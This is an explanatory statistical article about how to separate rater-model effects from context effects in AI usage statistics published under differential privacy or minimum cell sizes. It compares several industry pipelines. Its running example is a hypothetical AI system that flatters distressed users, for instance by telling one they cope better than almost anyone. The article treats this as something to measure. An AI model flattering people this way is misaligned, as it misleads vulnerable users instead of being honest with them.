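# Separating observer effects from context effects in privacy-protected AI usage statistics

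## The question, the model and the basic ideas of privacy protection

Privacy-protected AI usage statistics are figures that AI companies publish about how people use their systems and how those systems behave, without publishing the conversations themselves. Typically, a language model reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. The company adds up the answers, then withholds figures for small groups or adds random noise before publishing the results. A published rate therefore depends on how the AI system behaved, how the judge tends to classify conversations, and how the privacy step changed the figures.

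In an invented example, two rater models, A and B, each read conversations from three kinds of use and flag one behaviour, such as flattering the user.

| Context | Observer A | Observer B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Legal advice | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Emotional support | 17% | 9% | 8 |

The observers differ by 2 points in both coding help and legal advice, but by 8 in emotional support. The gap may be larger there because the AI system flatters people in distress in a way that only A recognises, or because A mistakes ordinary kindness for flattery. Both explanations would produce the same table, so we can't tell from the table which is right.

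### Splitting a report into its parts

An observer, here, is whoever or whatever produces a judgement about a conversation: a rater model with its question, a human reviewer, or the user. A context is the setting of use, such as a task, a language or a country. The model treats each report as a sum:

report = overall mean + context effect + observer effect + context-by-observer effect + conversation effect + error

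In symbols, when observer o judges conversation i in context c:

Y(c,o,i) = μ + α(c) + β(o) + αβ(c,o) + κ(c,i) + e(c,o,i)

Each report is 1 if the observer flags the conversation and 0 if not, so the average over a context is the flagging rate. The conversation effect covers whatever makes one conversation seem more flattering to any observer than others in the same context. The error term covers everything else, including differences in a rater model's answers when it reads the same conversation twice. Both largely average out over many conversations (with 1,000 conversations, a rate of 17% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points), and the hand calculation below ignores them.

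The six rates have a mean of 8%. The contexts average 3%, 8% and 13% across the two observers, so the context effects are −5, 0 and +5 points. Observer A averages 10% and B averages 6%, so the observer effects are +2 and −2 points. Without an interaction, A's rate in coding help would be 8 − 5 + 2 = 5%. Its actual rate is 4%, so the interaction is −1 point. The same subtraction gives the interactions for the other cells.

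| Cell | Rate | Mean | Context | Observer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding help | 4 | 8 | −5 | +2 | −1 |
| A, legal advice | 9 | 8 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| A, emotional support | 17 | 8 | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| B, coding help | 2 | 8 | −5 | −2 | +1 |
| B, legal advice | 7 | 8 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| B, emotional support | 9 | 8 | +5 | −2 | −2 |

The variance from each effect is its square averaged over the six cells. This is 16.7 squared points for context, 4 for observer and 2 for interaction, for a total of 22.7. Context accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation in this table.

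That describes only these three contexts and two observers. An analyst who treats them as a sample from a larger population needs to estimate the variance components of that population, allowing for interaction that affects the row and column averages. Analysis of variance does this. The sums of squares are 100 for context, 24 for observer and 12 for interaction, with 2, 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, so the mean squares are 50, 24 and 6. The estimated variance components are then (50 − 6)/2 = 22 for context, (24 − 6)/3 = 6 for observer, and 6 for interaction together with any sampling error that did not average out. The observer estimate comes from comparing only two raters and could be far off.

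A context effect that appears in both observers' ratings is the best evidence in the table that the AI system behaves differently in emotional support than in coding, or that people bring it different requests there. It isn't proof, because two rater models with the same blind spot would produce the same pattern. The observer effect concerns only the rater models. A has a lower threshold for calling something flattery in every context, and this difference cancels out when contexts are compared using one observer's ratings.

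The interaction doesn't drop out of comparisons between contexts. A finds a gap of 13 points between coding help and emotional support, while B finds a gap of 7, so a company's published account of its product would depend on which one it used. Analysing more conversations would not remove this difference. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed the same problem in benchmarks where one language model scores the answers of others. With a single judge and unlimited test items, the reliability of the comparison between systems cannot exceed the system variance divided by the sum of the system variance and the system-by-judge variance. If contexts take the place of systems, the ceiling in the example is 22/(22 + 6), or about 0.79. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Anand measured a ceiling of 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with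 six current models. When the judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986 on a smaller set of systems. The size of the interaction therefore depends on both the question and the model that answers it, which is why the definition of an observer includes both.

Whether an interaction is present, meaning that two observers disagree more in one context than in another, depends on the scale. In percentage points, emotional support differs from the other two contexts. In ratios, legal advice does, because A flags 2 times as often as B in coding help, 1.3 times in legal advice and 1.9 times in emotional support. Legal advice also stands out in log-odds, the usual scale for models of yes-or-no data, where the differences are 0.71, 0.27 and 0.73. Percentage points are the natural choice for released tables, because companies publish counts and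 add noise to counts.

### Two older traditions

The arithmetic comes from educational testing. Classical test theory had combined every source of inconsistency into one error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, gives raters, test items and occasions separate variance components. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains this approach and applies it to language models that mark essays. The theory also predicts how reliable a different design would be, such as one with more raters and fewer essays. In educational testing, the object of interest is the person taking the test and the raters are a source of unwanted variation, while in usage statistics the object of interest is the context.

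The same question arises in child psychiatry, where parents, teachers and children describe the same child differently. *Whose School Is Safe?* cites the classic finding that reports correlate at 0.28 on average between different types of informant and at 0.60 between informants of the same type. Many researchers attribute the gap to bias and noise, but it may also arise because the child really behaves differently at home and at school. Averaging the reports helps if the disagreement is noise, but it hides any real difference in the child's behavior.

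Kraemer, Measelle and colleagues (2003), in *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment*, proposed that researchers choose informants who differ in known ways, both in the context in which they see the child and in their perspective, so that the weaknesses of one offset those of another. They considered the right set of informants more important than a large number. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, first tested the construct validity of this approach, with 134 adolescents, their parents, and strangers who watched recordings of the adolescents talking to unfamiliar peers. Parents and strangers both gave an outside perspective, parents on behavior at home and strangers on behavior elsewhere, while the adolescents reported on themselves. The separate scores for trait, context and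 perspective related in distinct ways to external measures. Charamut and colleagues also criticize earlier users of the method for naming a component "context" and treating the name as proof that it measured context. The same mistake would be easy to make with a column of context effects from two rater models.

A parent rarely sees the classroom, so observer and context are confounded, whereas a rater model can read conversations about both coding and emotional support. When every observer judges every context, ideally by rating the same conversations, the design is crossed, and the subtraction in the table above becomes possible. In user feedback, observer and context are confounded again, because the people who rate coding conversations are those who use the system for coding. If they happen to be severe raters, the AI system will look worse at coding.

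### What raw transcripts would allow

With the raw transcripts, an analyst could do much more than subtract. The obvious first step is to run A again on conversations it has already judged, since some of the disagreement between A and B may come from A's answers varying between runs. Anand used three runs per judgement because a single run cannot separate run-to-run error from the finest level of interaction. At first, however, the service through which Anand reached the models returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

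The analyst could also have A and B read the same emotional-support conversations, so that a difference between samples isn't mistaken for a difference between judges. With flag rates of 17% for A and 9% for B, the two disagree on 8% of conversations if A flags everything B does, and on 26% if they never flag the same one. The most informative step is then to read the disputed cases. Reading a few dozen would probably show whether the messages are condolences or empty praise.

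Outsiders cannot read protected conversations to check how a model has categorized them. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use a rater model to answer questions about Claude conversations that the groups never saw. It acknowledged that errors in the resulting categories are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying text. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

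### Differential privacy

Companies have good reason to keep transcripts closed, and the most rigorous way to publish statistics from them is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that produces a release, and no one can check it by looking at the release alone. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, and let D and D′ be neighbours, meaning datasets that differ in exactly one record. In the form that Das and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, give, M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

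Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) uses ε = ln 2 in a worked example. At that value, one record can at most double the probability of any output. At ε = 0.1 it can raise the probability by at most about 10%, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised in 2025, reports a rough consensus that values up to 1 protect people well in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20.

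Differential privacy allows a release to reveal general facts. If the AI system flatters people in distress, a differentially private release may show this, and readers may draw conclusions about anyone who seeks emotional support from the system. They could have drawn the same conclusions without that person's data. The definition therefore permits learning about context or observer variance.

To meet the inequality, a company first works out the sensitivity of the statistic, which is the most that one protected unit can change it. The six flag counts behind the example have a sensitivity of 2, because a conversation belongs to one context but both observers may flag it, so removing it can lower two counts by 1 each. If the company also has to protect the totals per context, a third count can change by 1 and the sensitivity is 3. The Laplace mechanism then adds an independent random draw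 to each count. The draw is centred on zero, and its density at z is proportional to exp(−ε|z|/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity. Its typical size is Δ/ε.

The privacy guarantee holds because the true counts in two neighbouring datasets differ by at most Δ in total. The distances from any given output to the two sets of true counts therefore also differ by at most Δ in total, so the ratio of the output's probability densities under the two datasets is at most exp(ε × Δ/Δ) = e^ε.

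Some authors take "differ in one record" to mean adding or removing a record, and others take it to mean replacing one. Replacing a coding conversation that both observers flagged with an emotional-support conversation that both flagged changes four counts, twice as many as adding or removing either conversation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) therefore calls the replacement definition about twice as strong, so two releases with the same stated ε may offer different protection.

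The privacy budgets of separate releases from the same data add up, a property called composition. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1, which together use at most 1. If the company publishes A's counts at ε = 0.5 and B's at ε = 0.5, it has used 1, because both observers read the same conversations. No conversation belongs to more than one context, however, so publishing counts for three contexts uses no more of the budget than publishing them for one. A crossed design therefore uses additional budget for each extra observer, but not for each extra context.

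The other property is that post-processing keeps the original guarantee, as long as the analyst works only from the released numbers and doesn't go back to the data. The analyst can therefore apply the whole hand calculation above to noisy counts with no further loss of privacy. Post-processing can still introduce errors. Changing negative noisy counts to zero, for example, pushes small cells upward on average. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, observes that a language model's summary of a noisy table can keep the privacy guarantee and still get a comparison backwards.

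Many systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This allows rare outright failures. As Near and Darais point out, publishing the full data of one person picked at random from n people still qualifies if δ exceeds 1/n, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

### A conversation or a person

This guarantee protects one record, which may be a single conversation or everything one user ever wrote. Near and Darais illustrate the difference with a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Protecting each purchase hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but not that the customer bought hundreds. Similarly, if someone had forty conversations about a divorce, removing them one at a time applies the limit forty times. At ε = 0.1 per conversation, the person's presence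 can therefore change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^4, about 55.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define neighbours in *URANIA*, a Google system for summarising chatbot use, as datasets that differ by one conversation. Razeghi notes that this sets no fixed limit for a user who contributes many. To protect users, a company has to bound what each contributes, either by keeping at most k of a user's conversations or, as Razeghi does, by adding up a user's contributions and shrinking the total to a set maximum. The sensitivity, Δ, depends on this bound. With at most five conversations per user and two observers, Δ in the example rises from 2 to 10, and the noise grows fivefold at the same ε. A cap can also skew the rates, which is harder to notice. If heavy users concentrate in emotional support, the cap removes more of their conversations there than elsewhere, and the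 rate for that context moves towards the rate among occasional users.

### Minimum cell sizes

The older and simpler protection is a minimum cell size. A cell is one entry of the table, such as the number of legal-advice conversations that A flagged. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) describes the rule, common in official statistics, of publishing the exact count if it reaches a threshold and withholding it otherwise. Some companies also merge small groups into larger ones. The term "suppression" covers both withholding and merging.

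A threshold gives no differential privacy at any ε. If the minimum is 20 and a cell holds exactly 20 conversations, removing one makes the cell disappear. The probability that the cell is published falls from 1 to 0, and no finite factor bounds that change. Someone who already knew of 19 of the conversations learns from the cell's presence that there was a twentieth. *Persuasive Privacy* proves a different kind of guarantee for thresholds, but the strength of that guarantee depends on how firmly the reader already believed that the count was small.

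Readers can also work out some withheld cells by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must be high. Anthropic doesn't count this as a harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation, or a small identifiable group. The privacy specialists it hired at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the release and failed. Their result is evidence about one release and one team of attackers, and doesn't extend to the next release or to several combined. Das and Drechsler conclude from the mathematics of database reconstruction that minimum-record rules are not adequate in general.

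Noise and suppression distort the analyst's data in different ways. Noise changes every cell by a random amount, and the company can publish the distribution of that amount. Suppression removes small cells and leaves large ones exact, so which cells are missing depends on the rates being studied. If the company had 200 emotional-support conversations and a minimum of 20 per cell, it would publish A's count of 34 flags but suppress B's count of 18.

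## How usage statistics are made and what each step removes

Suppose that in one of the forty conversations about a divorce, the user asks how courts decide custody, then writes at length about feeling alone. The AI system replies that the user is coping better than almost anyone would. Observer A flags this as flattery and observer B does not. At this point the company has all the data an analyst would need: the text, both observers' verdicts on it, and the account that links this conversation to the other thirty-nine. How much of this reaches the public depends on the pipeline, the series of steps that turns transcripts into a release.

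### Anthropic Insights: clusters and minimum sizes

Anthropic Insights, called Clio until 2026, sorts conversations into groups and describes each group in a few words. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works. It first applies facets, which are fixed questions about every conversation in a sample. A simple program can answer some of them, such as how many turns the conversation has, but others, such as what task the user wants done, need a language model. In a study of flattery, A's question and B's question would each be a facet. The answers form a table with one row per conversation, and this is the last stage at which the two verdicts on the divorce conversation appear together.

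Adding a second observer here would be cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for extracting a facet.

One facet is a short summary of the user's request, and the model has instructions to leave private details out of it. Human reviewers checked 200 summaries and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary omitted some of them. The divorce conversation is also long and covers several topics, so its summary may mention only custody.

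To form contexts, the system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the embeddings using k-means clustering, which starts with k centres, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the clusters barely change. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands. Tamkin and colleagues regard types of conversation as a continuum without natural gaps, so the borders between clusters depend partly on k and partly on the question the summaries answer.

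Moving the border between two clusters changes the variance components. Suppose legal advice contains 1,000 conversations, and the clustering adds 250 like the one about the divorce, which observers A and B flag at their emotional-support rates of 17% and 9%. Neither observer changes any verdicts, but A's rate for legal advice rises from 9% to 10.6%, and B's from 7% to 7.4%. For A, the gap between legal advice and emotional support narrows from 8 points to 6.4. The gap between the observers in legal advice widens from 2 points to 3.2.

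The system then discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe both minimums but don't give the numbers. The account minimum matters because the user with forty conversations could fill a cluster alone. That cluster would pass a minimum of 20 conversations but not a minimum of 20 accounts.

For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a description, again with instructions to leave out anything private. Another model check removes clusters of any size whose descriptions still contain private information, which includes details that would identify a business of 15 people or a village of 100. If descriptions of emotional support fail this check more often than descriptions of coding, emotional support will be underrepresented in the results.

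An analyst at Anthropic sees the surviving clusters on a map and can colour them by the share of conversations with a given facet answer, such as a refusal. If A's and B's questions were the facets, the map would amount to the six-cell table with many more rows. But A's and B's verdicts would no longer be paired by conversation, so the analyst couldn't tell how often they disagreed about the same one.

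Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. They considered one hard to apply because the system produces rich text. Unlike a count, a written description has no known sensitivity, since one unusual conversation in the sample could put a town or an illness into it, and there is no obvious way to add a random number to a sentence. They name k-anonymity as equally difficult. It requires every record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others, but free text has no fixed set of details to compare.

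### Urania: noise at every step

Liu and colleagues object that this kind of protection depends on how well a particular language model follows instructions, which may change with the next version. They designed Urania so that its privacy guarantee holds whatever the model does.

Urania also starts with a summary and an embedding for each conversation. A differentially private version of k-means computes the cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one. The centres are safe to release, but the assignments are not, because each describes a single conversation. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same restriction, where a company can publish the group sizes with noise added, but not which conversation belongs to which group.

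Urania next adds noise to the size of every cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. Unlike an ordinary minimum cell size, this threshold is compatible with differential privacy, because Urania compares it with the noisy size rather than the true one. The comparison is therefore post-processing and uses no extra privacy budget. An empty cluster can still pass if the noise is large enough. In that case, Urania picks keywords at random, so the release may include a topic that nobody raised.

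The system samples conversations from each cluster that passes. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, typically of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts. Since one conversation can change five counts, the noise has to be five times as large as it would be for one count with the same privacy budget.

Suppose the keyword counts have a privacy budget of 0.5, so the typical size of the noise is 10, and the sample contains 100 conversations. If 70 of them have the keyword "divorce", that keyword will probably stand out. If 20 have "loneliness", it probably won't, because among 200 keywords that appear in no conversation, the largest noisy count would typically be about 50.

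A language model then summarizes the cluster using only the most frequent keywords. It doesn't see the conversations at this stage, so its summary can't weaken the privacy guarantee. The divorce conversation has contributed at most five words, and none if it wasn't in the sample.

The total privacy budget is the sum of three parts:

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist

Here ε_c is the privacy budget for the cluster centres, ε_size for the noisy sizes and ε_hist for the keyword counts. With 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the total is 1. The clustering also contributes a δ. The guarantee applies to individual conversations rather than to users. The formula takes the keyword list as given. Liu and colleagues also describe ways to build the list from the private conversations, which require additional privacy budget. A list built from public chats requires none, but it may lack words for topics that come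 up only in private ones.

Liu and colleagues omitted Clio's additional facets from Urania for simplicity. This version of Urania therefore produces no rate of flattery for any observer, and an analyst can learn only which topics were common enough to be kept.

Cohen and colleagues designed Calliope as an alternative that doesn't use embeddings. A language model proposes topics from noisy keyword counts and then sorts the conversations into them. With a small privacy budget, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, whereas Cohen and colleagues expect Urania's clusters to become somewhat random. If no keywords survive, the model still proposes topics, but the list of contexts would then come from its general knowledge. Any noisy sizes published with the list would still come from the conversations.

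### Urania applied to image conversations

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) includes the yes-or-no questions that the original Urania lacked. The study sampled 2.1 million conversations, with more than 5.2 million prompts, from 90 days in early 2026. All were conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, in which people used Nano Banana, Google's family of models for making and editing images. A model sorted the conversations into five categories by purpose, and Urania grouped them into clusters within each category. The researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, which left 831: 375 for viral and social images, 191 for marketing, 135 for products, 66 for architecture and 64 for education.

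Suppose the user from the earlier example asks Gemini to remove a former spouse from a family photograph. The model would put this conversation under recreation and personal expression. In that category, the researchers read the cluster titles and kept only those that matched trends they knew from the press, social media and blog posts. This edit isn't an obvious trend, so the conversation might well drop out at this step. The figures for "viral and social" images therefore describe selected trends, not personal use in general, and some of the contrast with the other four categories comes from that selection.

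A Gemini model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting or remove people. The researchers converted the answers into percentages for each cluster, but the paper mostly shows percentages for whole categories and their subdivisions. For example, nearly 80% of the viral and social conversations involved people in the image.

Each of these 21 questions is about something different, so every feature has only one observer. An analyst therefore can't tell whether architects specify positions more often than teachers do or whether the model recognises such requests more easily in architectural language. The paper's list of definitions covers only 20 features. For others, such as changes of clothing, the paper reports results without the wording of the question, so a reader doesn't know exactly what the observer was asked to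 judge.

All the questions concern what users requested. The researchers analysed no images, and they acknowledge that a prompt such as "make this look like this" reveals little without them. The study therefore has no direct information on how the AI system behaved.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues state that the privacy guarantee protects a single conversation, that conversations were selected by Poisson subsampling, and that the total privacy budget is at most ε = 0.04 with δ = 0. They don't give the noise scale or the sampling rate, or say whether the minimum cluster size of 50 applied to noisy or true sizes. If it applied to true sizes, the release would not satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0.

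Subsampling probably explains how such a small budget could support so many figures. In Poisson subsampling, each conversation enters the sample independently with the same probability, s. An attacker who wants to learn about one conversation then has to allow for the likelihood that it was never in the sample. If the analysis of the sample satisfies ε′-differential privacy, the release satisfies ε-differential privacy with

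ε = ln(1 + s × (e^ε′ − 1))

OpenAI uses the same relation for its own statistics. A total of 0.04 allows ε′ = 1 if the sampling rate is 2.4%, ε′ = 2 if it is 0.64%, and ε′ = 4 if it is 0.08%. Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe their sample as only a small fraction of total use, which is consistent with any of these rates.

A rough calculation shows how much subsampling reduces the noise. One conversation can change the size of one cluster and up to 21 feature counts, so the sensitivity is 22. The average cluster has about 2,500 conversations at most. Applying ε = 0.04 directly, without subsampling, would have produced Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 780 conversations, or 31 percentage points in an average cluster. With ε′ = 2, the standard deviation falls to about 16 conversations, or 0.6 points. In a cluster of 50 conversations, however, the same noise is 31 points. The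 true noise is probably larger for the same ε′, because this calculation gives the whole privacy budget to one table, while the study also used some of it for clustering, keywords and comparisons between countries.

Without the true scale, readers can't judge which differences exceed the noise, such as the one between Germany (28.2%) and the United States (28.1%) in the ranking of countries by requests for precise positioning. Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as directional and only partly ordinal.

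The country rankings include only countries with more than 100 conversations that have the feature, rather than more than 100 conversations in total. A country with 400 conversations would qualify for the lighting ranking at a rate of 28% (112 conversations), but not at 24% (96). Countries with few conversations can therefore appear only if their rates are high. Somalia is first in that ranking, at 28.4%, and a reader can't tell how much this filter contributed to its rank.

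For someone with forty conversations in the period, the budget of 0.04 per conversation adds up to 1.6.

### Provably Private Insights: classification inside secure hardware

In the pipelines above, users have to trust the company to run the steps it describes. Google built Provably Private Insights so that outsiders can check whether some of those steps are run as described. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a phone app that transcribes and summarises audio. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical design.

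Suppose the user records a meeting with a divorce lawyer and has switched on the setting that shares data for improving the app. If the phone selects the transcript, it encrypts the text and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs. Both the service and the programs run in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents Google should be unable to read. Google's open model Gemma runs there and assigns the transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through indirect signals such as processing times and the lengths of encrypted files.

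The model processes each upload separately, with no memory of previous ones, so a transcript can affect only the category it is assigned. This keeps the sensitivity small. It also helps analysts, because the classification of one transcript can't depend on earlier ones.

The categories can come from the data or from a list that the analyst supplies. With a supplied list, the release can include every category, even rare ones. If the categories come from the data, the mere appearance of a rare category could reveal that someone's transcript belonged to it, so the system also has to apply a threshold.

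The public policy fixes ε, δ, the noise algorithm and the number of releases to which an upload may contribute. It doesn't fix the question the model answers, because the privacy guarantee holds for any question. Lagzdin and Ramage present this as an advantage, since developers can change the prompt often. But changing the prompt also changes the observer, which is a weakness for analysts. Two releases under the same policy could differ because people used the app differently or because Google had reworded the question.

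Lagzdin and Ramage also propose that a model inside the hardware judge the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. The statistics would then cover the system's own behaviour, and having two such judges read the same transcripts would form a crossed design. Google would have to plan that design in advance, because each upload can contribute to only a limited number of releases and the key service deletes the keys after a set time. An analyst who starts to doubt one judge's verdicts a year later can't have another judge read the same transcripts.

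The two descriptions differ on what the guarantee protects. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee user-level, with ε = 1 in their example. Cheu and colleagues define the protected unit as a single upload from a device and list more flexible units as future work.

### OpenAI: fixed categories and single messages

OpenAI sorts messages into fixed categories instead of searching for clusters. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, describes an automated pipeline that classified a representative sample of conversations. The HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software first removed personal details, then language models applied the labels, and no one on the research team read the messages. For employment data, the researchers sent queries to a "data clean room", a closed system that never gave them individual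 records. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives the clean room's minimum as 100 users per result. Neither the HBS summary nor the United Nations University one mentions added noise.

OpenAI Signals, a regular series that began in February 2026, does add noise. By October 2026 it covered messages from July 2024 to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Version 1.0, whose method is described here, used 100,000 messages from each month. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a single model, gpt-5-mini, labelled each message after reading up to ten earlier ones for context. The labels record the topic, whether the message concerns work, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something. They do not record how ChatGPT replied.

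This method can place the divorce conversation in more than one context. The question about custody would probably count as seeking information or practical guidance, and the messages about loneliness as self-expression. But the release doesn't link messages from the same conversation, so the analyst can't estimate the conversation effect. The analyst can still compare the same contexts from month to month because the categories are fixed, whereas a new round of clustering may change the boundaries between contexts.

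Sampling by message also changes how much each conversation counts. In the earlier study, the researchers sampled conversations and picked one message at random from each. OpenAI samples Signals messages directly, so a conversation with forty messages counts forty times as much as a conversation with one message. If people in distress have longer conversations, self-expression will make up a larger share in Signals than in the earlier study, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

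OpenAI describes the noise in the README for version 1.0. The release contains 24 breakdowns, such as topic by month and age group by month. One message can appear in at most 21 of them, since it can't come from both India and the United States, for example. In each one it has a weight of at most 1.5, which corrects for changes in how OpenAI logged messages. OpenAI adds Gaussian noise, for which the relevant sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

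Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

Adding the changes directly, as for Laplace noise, would give 31.5. Using the square root would also reduce the extra noise needed for a second observer, because doubling the number of breakdowns would raise this sensitivity by only 41%.

The target is ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages sampled users sent in the period. This δ is larger than Near and Darais would recommend, although OpenAI's procedure doesn't publish whole messages.

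OpenAI then uses the subsampling relation to reduce the noise, but does not give the sampling rate. The noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 5 messages if the 100,000 messages were 1% of the total, and about 14 if they were all of it.

Readers can't convert noise measured in messages into percentage points, because OpenAI publishes shares instead of counts. Noise of 5 messages is half a point in a group of 1,000 messages and 5 points in a group of 100. OpenAI ranks countries and US states by use per person but doesn't publish the amounts, so an analyst can't tell how far apart they are. OpenAI also merges rare work activities into one category. OpenAI (2026) states that it withholds figures for small groups, but doesn't give the minimum size.

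The protected unit is a single message, the narrowest unit in any of these systems. OpenAI elsewhere describes the protection as hiding the presence of any individual or small group, but the calculation in the README covers only one message, and the user with forty conversations may have sent hundreds.

None of these releases gives the verdicts of two observers on the same behaviour.

| Release | Contexts | Observers | Cell contents | Noise | Minimum size | Protected unit |
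|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Clusters of similar conversations | One model answer per facet | Cluster size and share with each answer | None | Accounts and conversations; numbers unpublished | No formal unit |
| Urania | Clusters of similar conversations | None for behaviour; a model picks keywords | Summary from keywords; sizes could also be released | On centres, sizes and keyword counts | Threshold on noisy size | Conversation |
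| Gemini image study | 831 clusters in five categories; countries | One model, 21 different questions | Percentage of "yes" answers | Scale unpublished; total ε at most 0.04 | 50 conversations per cluster; over 100 "yes" answers per country | Conversation |
| Provably Private Insights in Recorder | Categories of transcript | One model; prompt can change | Total per category | ε = 1 in the published example | Threshold if categories come from the data | One upload, or one user, depending on the description |
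| ChatGPT usage study | Topics and user groups | Model classifiers | Shares of use | None mentioned | 100 users in the clean room | No formal unit |
| OpenAI Signals, version 1.0 | Months, topics, places and user groups | One model | Shares of messages; ranks for places | Gaussian, ε = 2, δ = 1/N | Number unpublished; rare work activities merged | Message |

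## Which variance components an aggregate table can identify

Even if a company published two observers' verdicts on the same behaviour, the layout of its table would determine which variance components an analyst could recover. Suppose for now that the published figures are exact, with no noise added. A component is identifiable if data of the published kind would determine it uniquely given unlimited contexts and observers, with the number of conversations in each cell unchanged.

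### Separate totals for observers and contexts

The least informative kind of release gives one overall rate for each observer and one for each context. Statisticians call these rates margins because they would appear at the edges of the full table.

Suppose A reads 100 coding conversations and 900 emotional-support ones, while B reads 900 and 100. At the usual rates, A flags 4 + 153 = 157 of its 1,000 conversations (15.7%) and B flags 18 + 9 = 27 (2.7%), a gap of 13 points. If each observer read equal numbers from both contexts, A would flag 10.5% and B 5.5%, a gap of 5 points. The other 8 points arise because A read mostly emotional-support conversations, which both observers flag more often.

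The unequal mix also distorts the totals for contexts. The rate pooled over both observers is 2.2% in coding and 16.2% in emotional support. The gap is 14 points instead of 10 because the stricter observer read most of the emotional-support conversations.

An analyst who knows how many conversations of each kind each observer read can try to correct for this by assuming no interaction. The four rates then depend on three unknowns: B's rate in coding, the observer gap and the context gap. The margins give three independent equations, and solving them yields an observer gap of 5 points and a context gap of 10. Both are right, but only because the two samples mirror each other. If B had read 500 conversations of each kind, the same method would give an observer gap of 6.8 points, because the estimate would include part of the interaction.

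Margins don't isolate the components even when every observer reads the same mix. In the full example with three contexts, the context averages of 3%, 8% and 13% have a variance of 25 squared points, and the observer averages of 10% and 6% have a variance of 8. Leaving sampling error aside, these estimate

variance of context averages = σ²(context) + σ²(interaction)/2

variance of observer averages = σ²(observer) + σ²(interaction)/3

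That makes two equations with three unknowns. The values from the hand calculation, 22 for context, 6 for observer and 6 for interaction, satisfy both equations, but so do 25, 8 and 0. The analyst learns only that context variance is at most about 25 and observer variance at most about 8.

### A rate for every context and observer

The full table of six rates directly shows the interaction, which is the third unknown. Unequal mixes are also no longer a problem, because the analyst can compare A with B within each context.

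The interaction still contains sampling error. Each cell holds a single number, so the table doesn't show how much that number would change if the observer read a different sample. Larger designs have the same limit. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed persons with models, prompt templates and two further factors, with one observation per combination. That design gives mean squares for all 31 effects but can't separate the highest-order interaction from residual error.

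An identifiable component can still be very badly estimated. The observer mean square of 24 in the example comes from one comparison between two raters. If observer effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for its expected value runs from about 5 to about 24,000. Dividing by the three contexts puts the upper limit for observer variance near 8,000 squared percentage points, although percentages can't have a variance above 2,500. To narrow this interval, the analyst needs more observers, because more conversations or contexts would help little.

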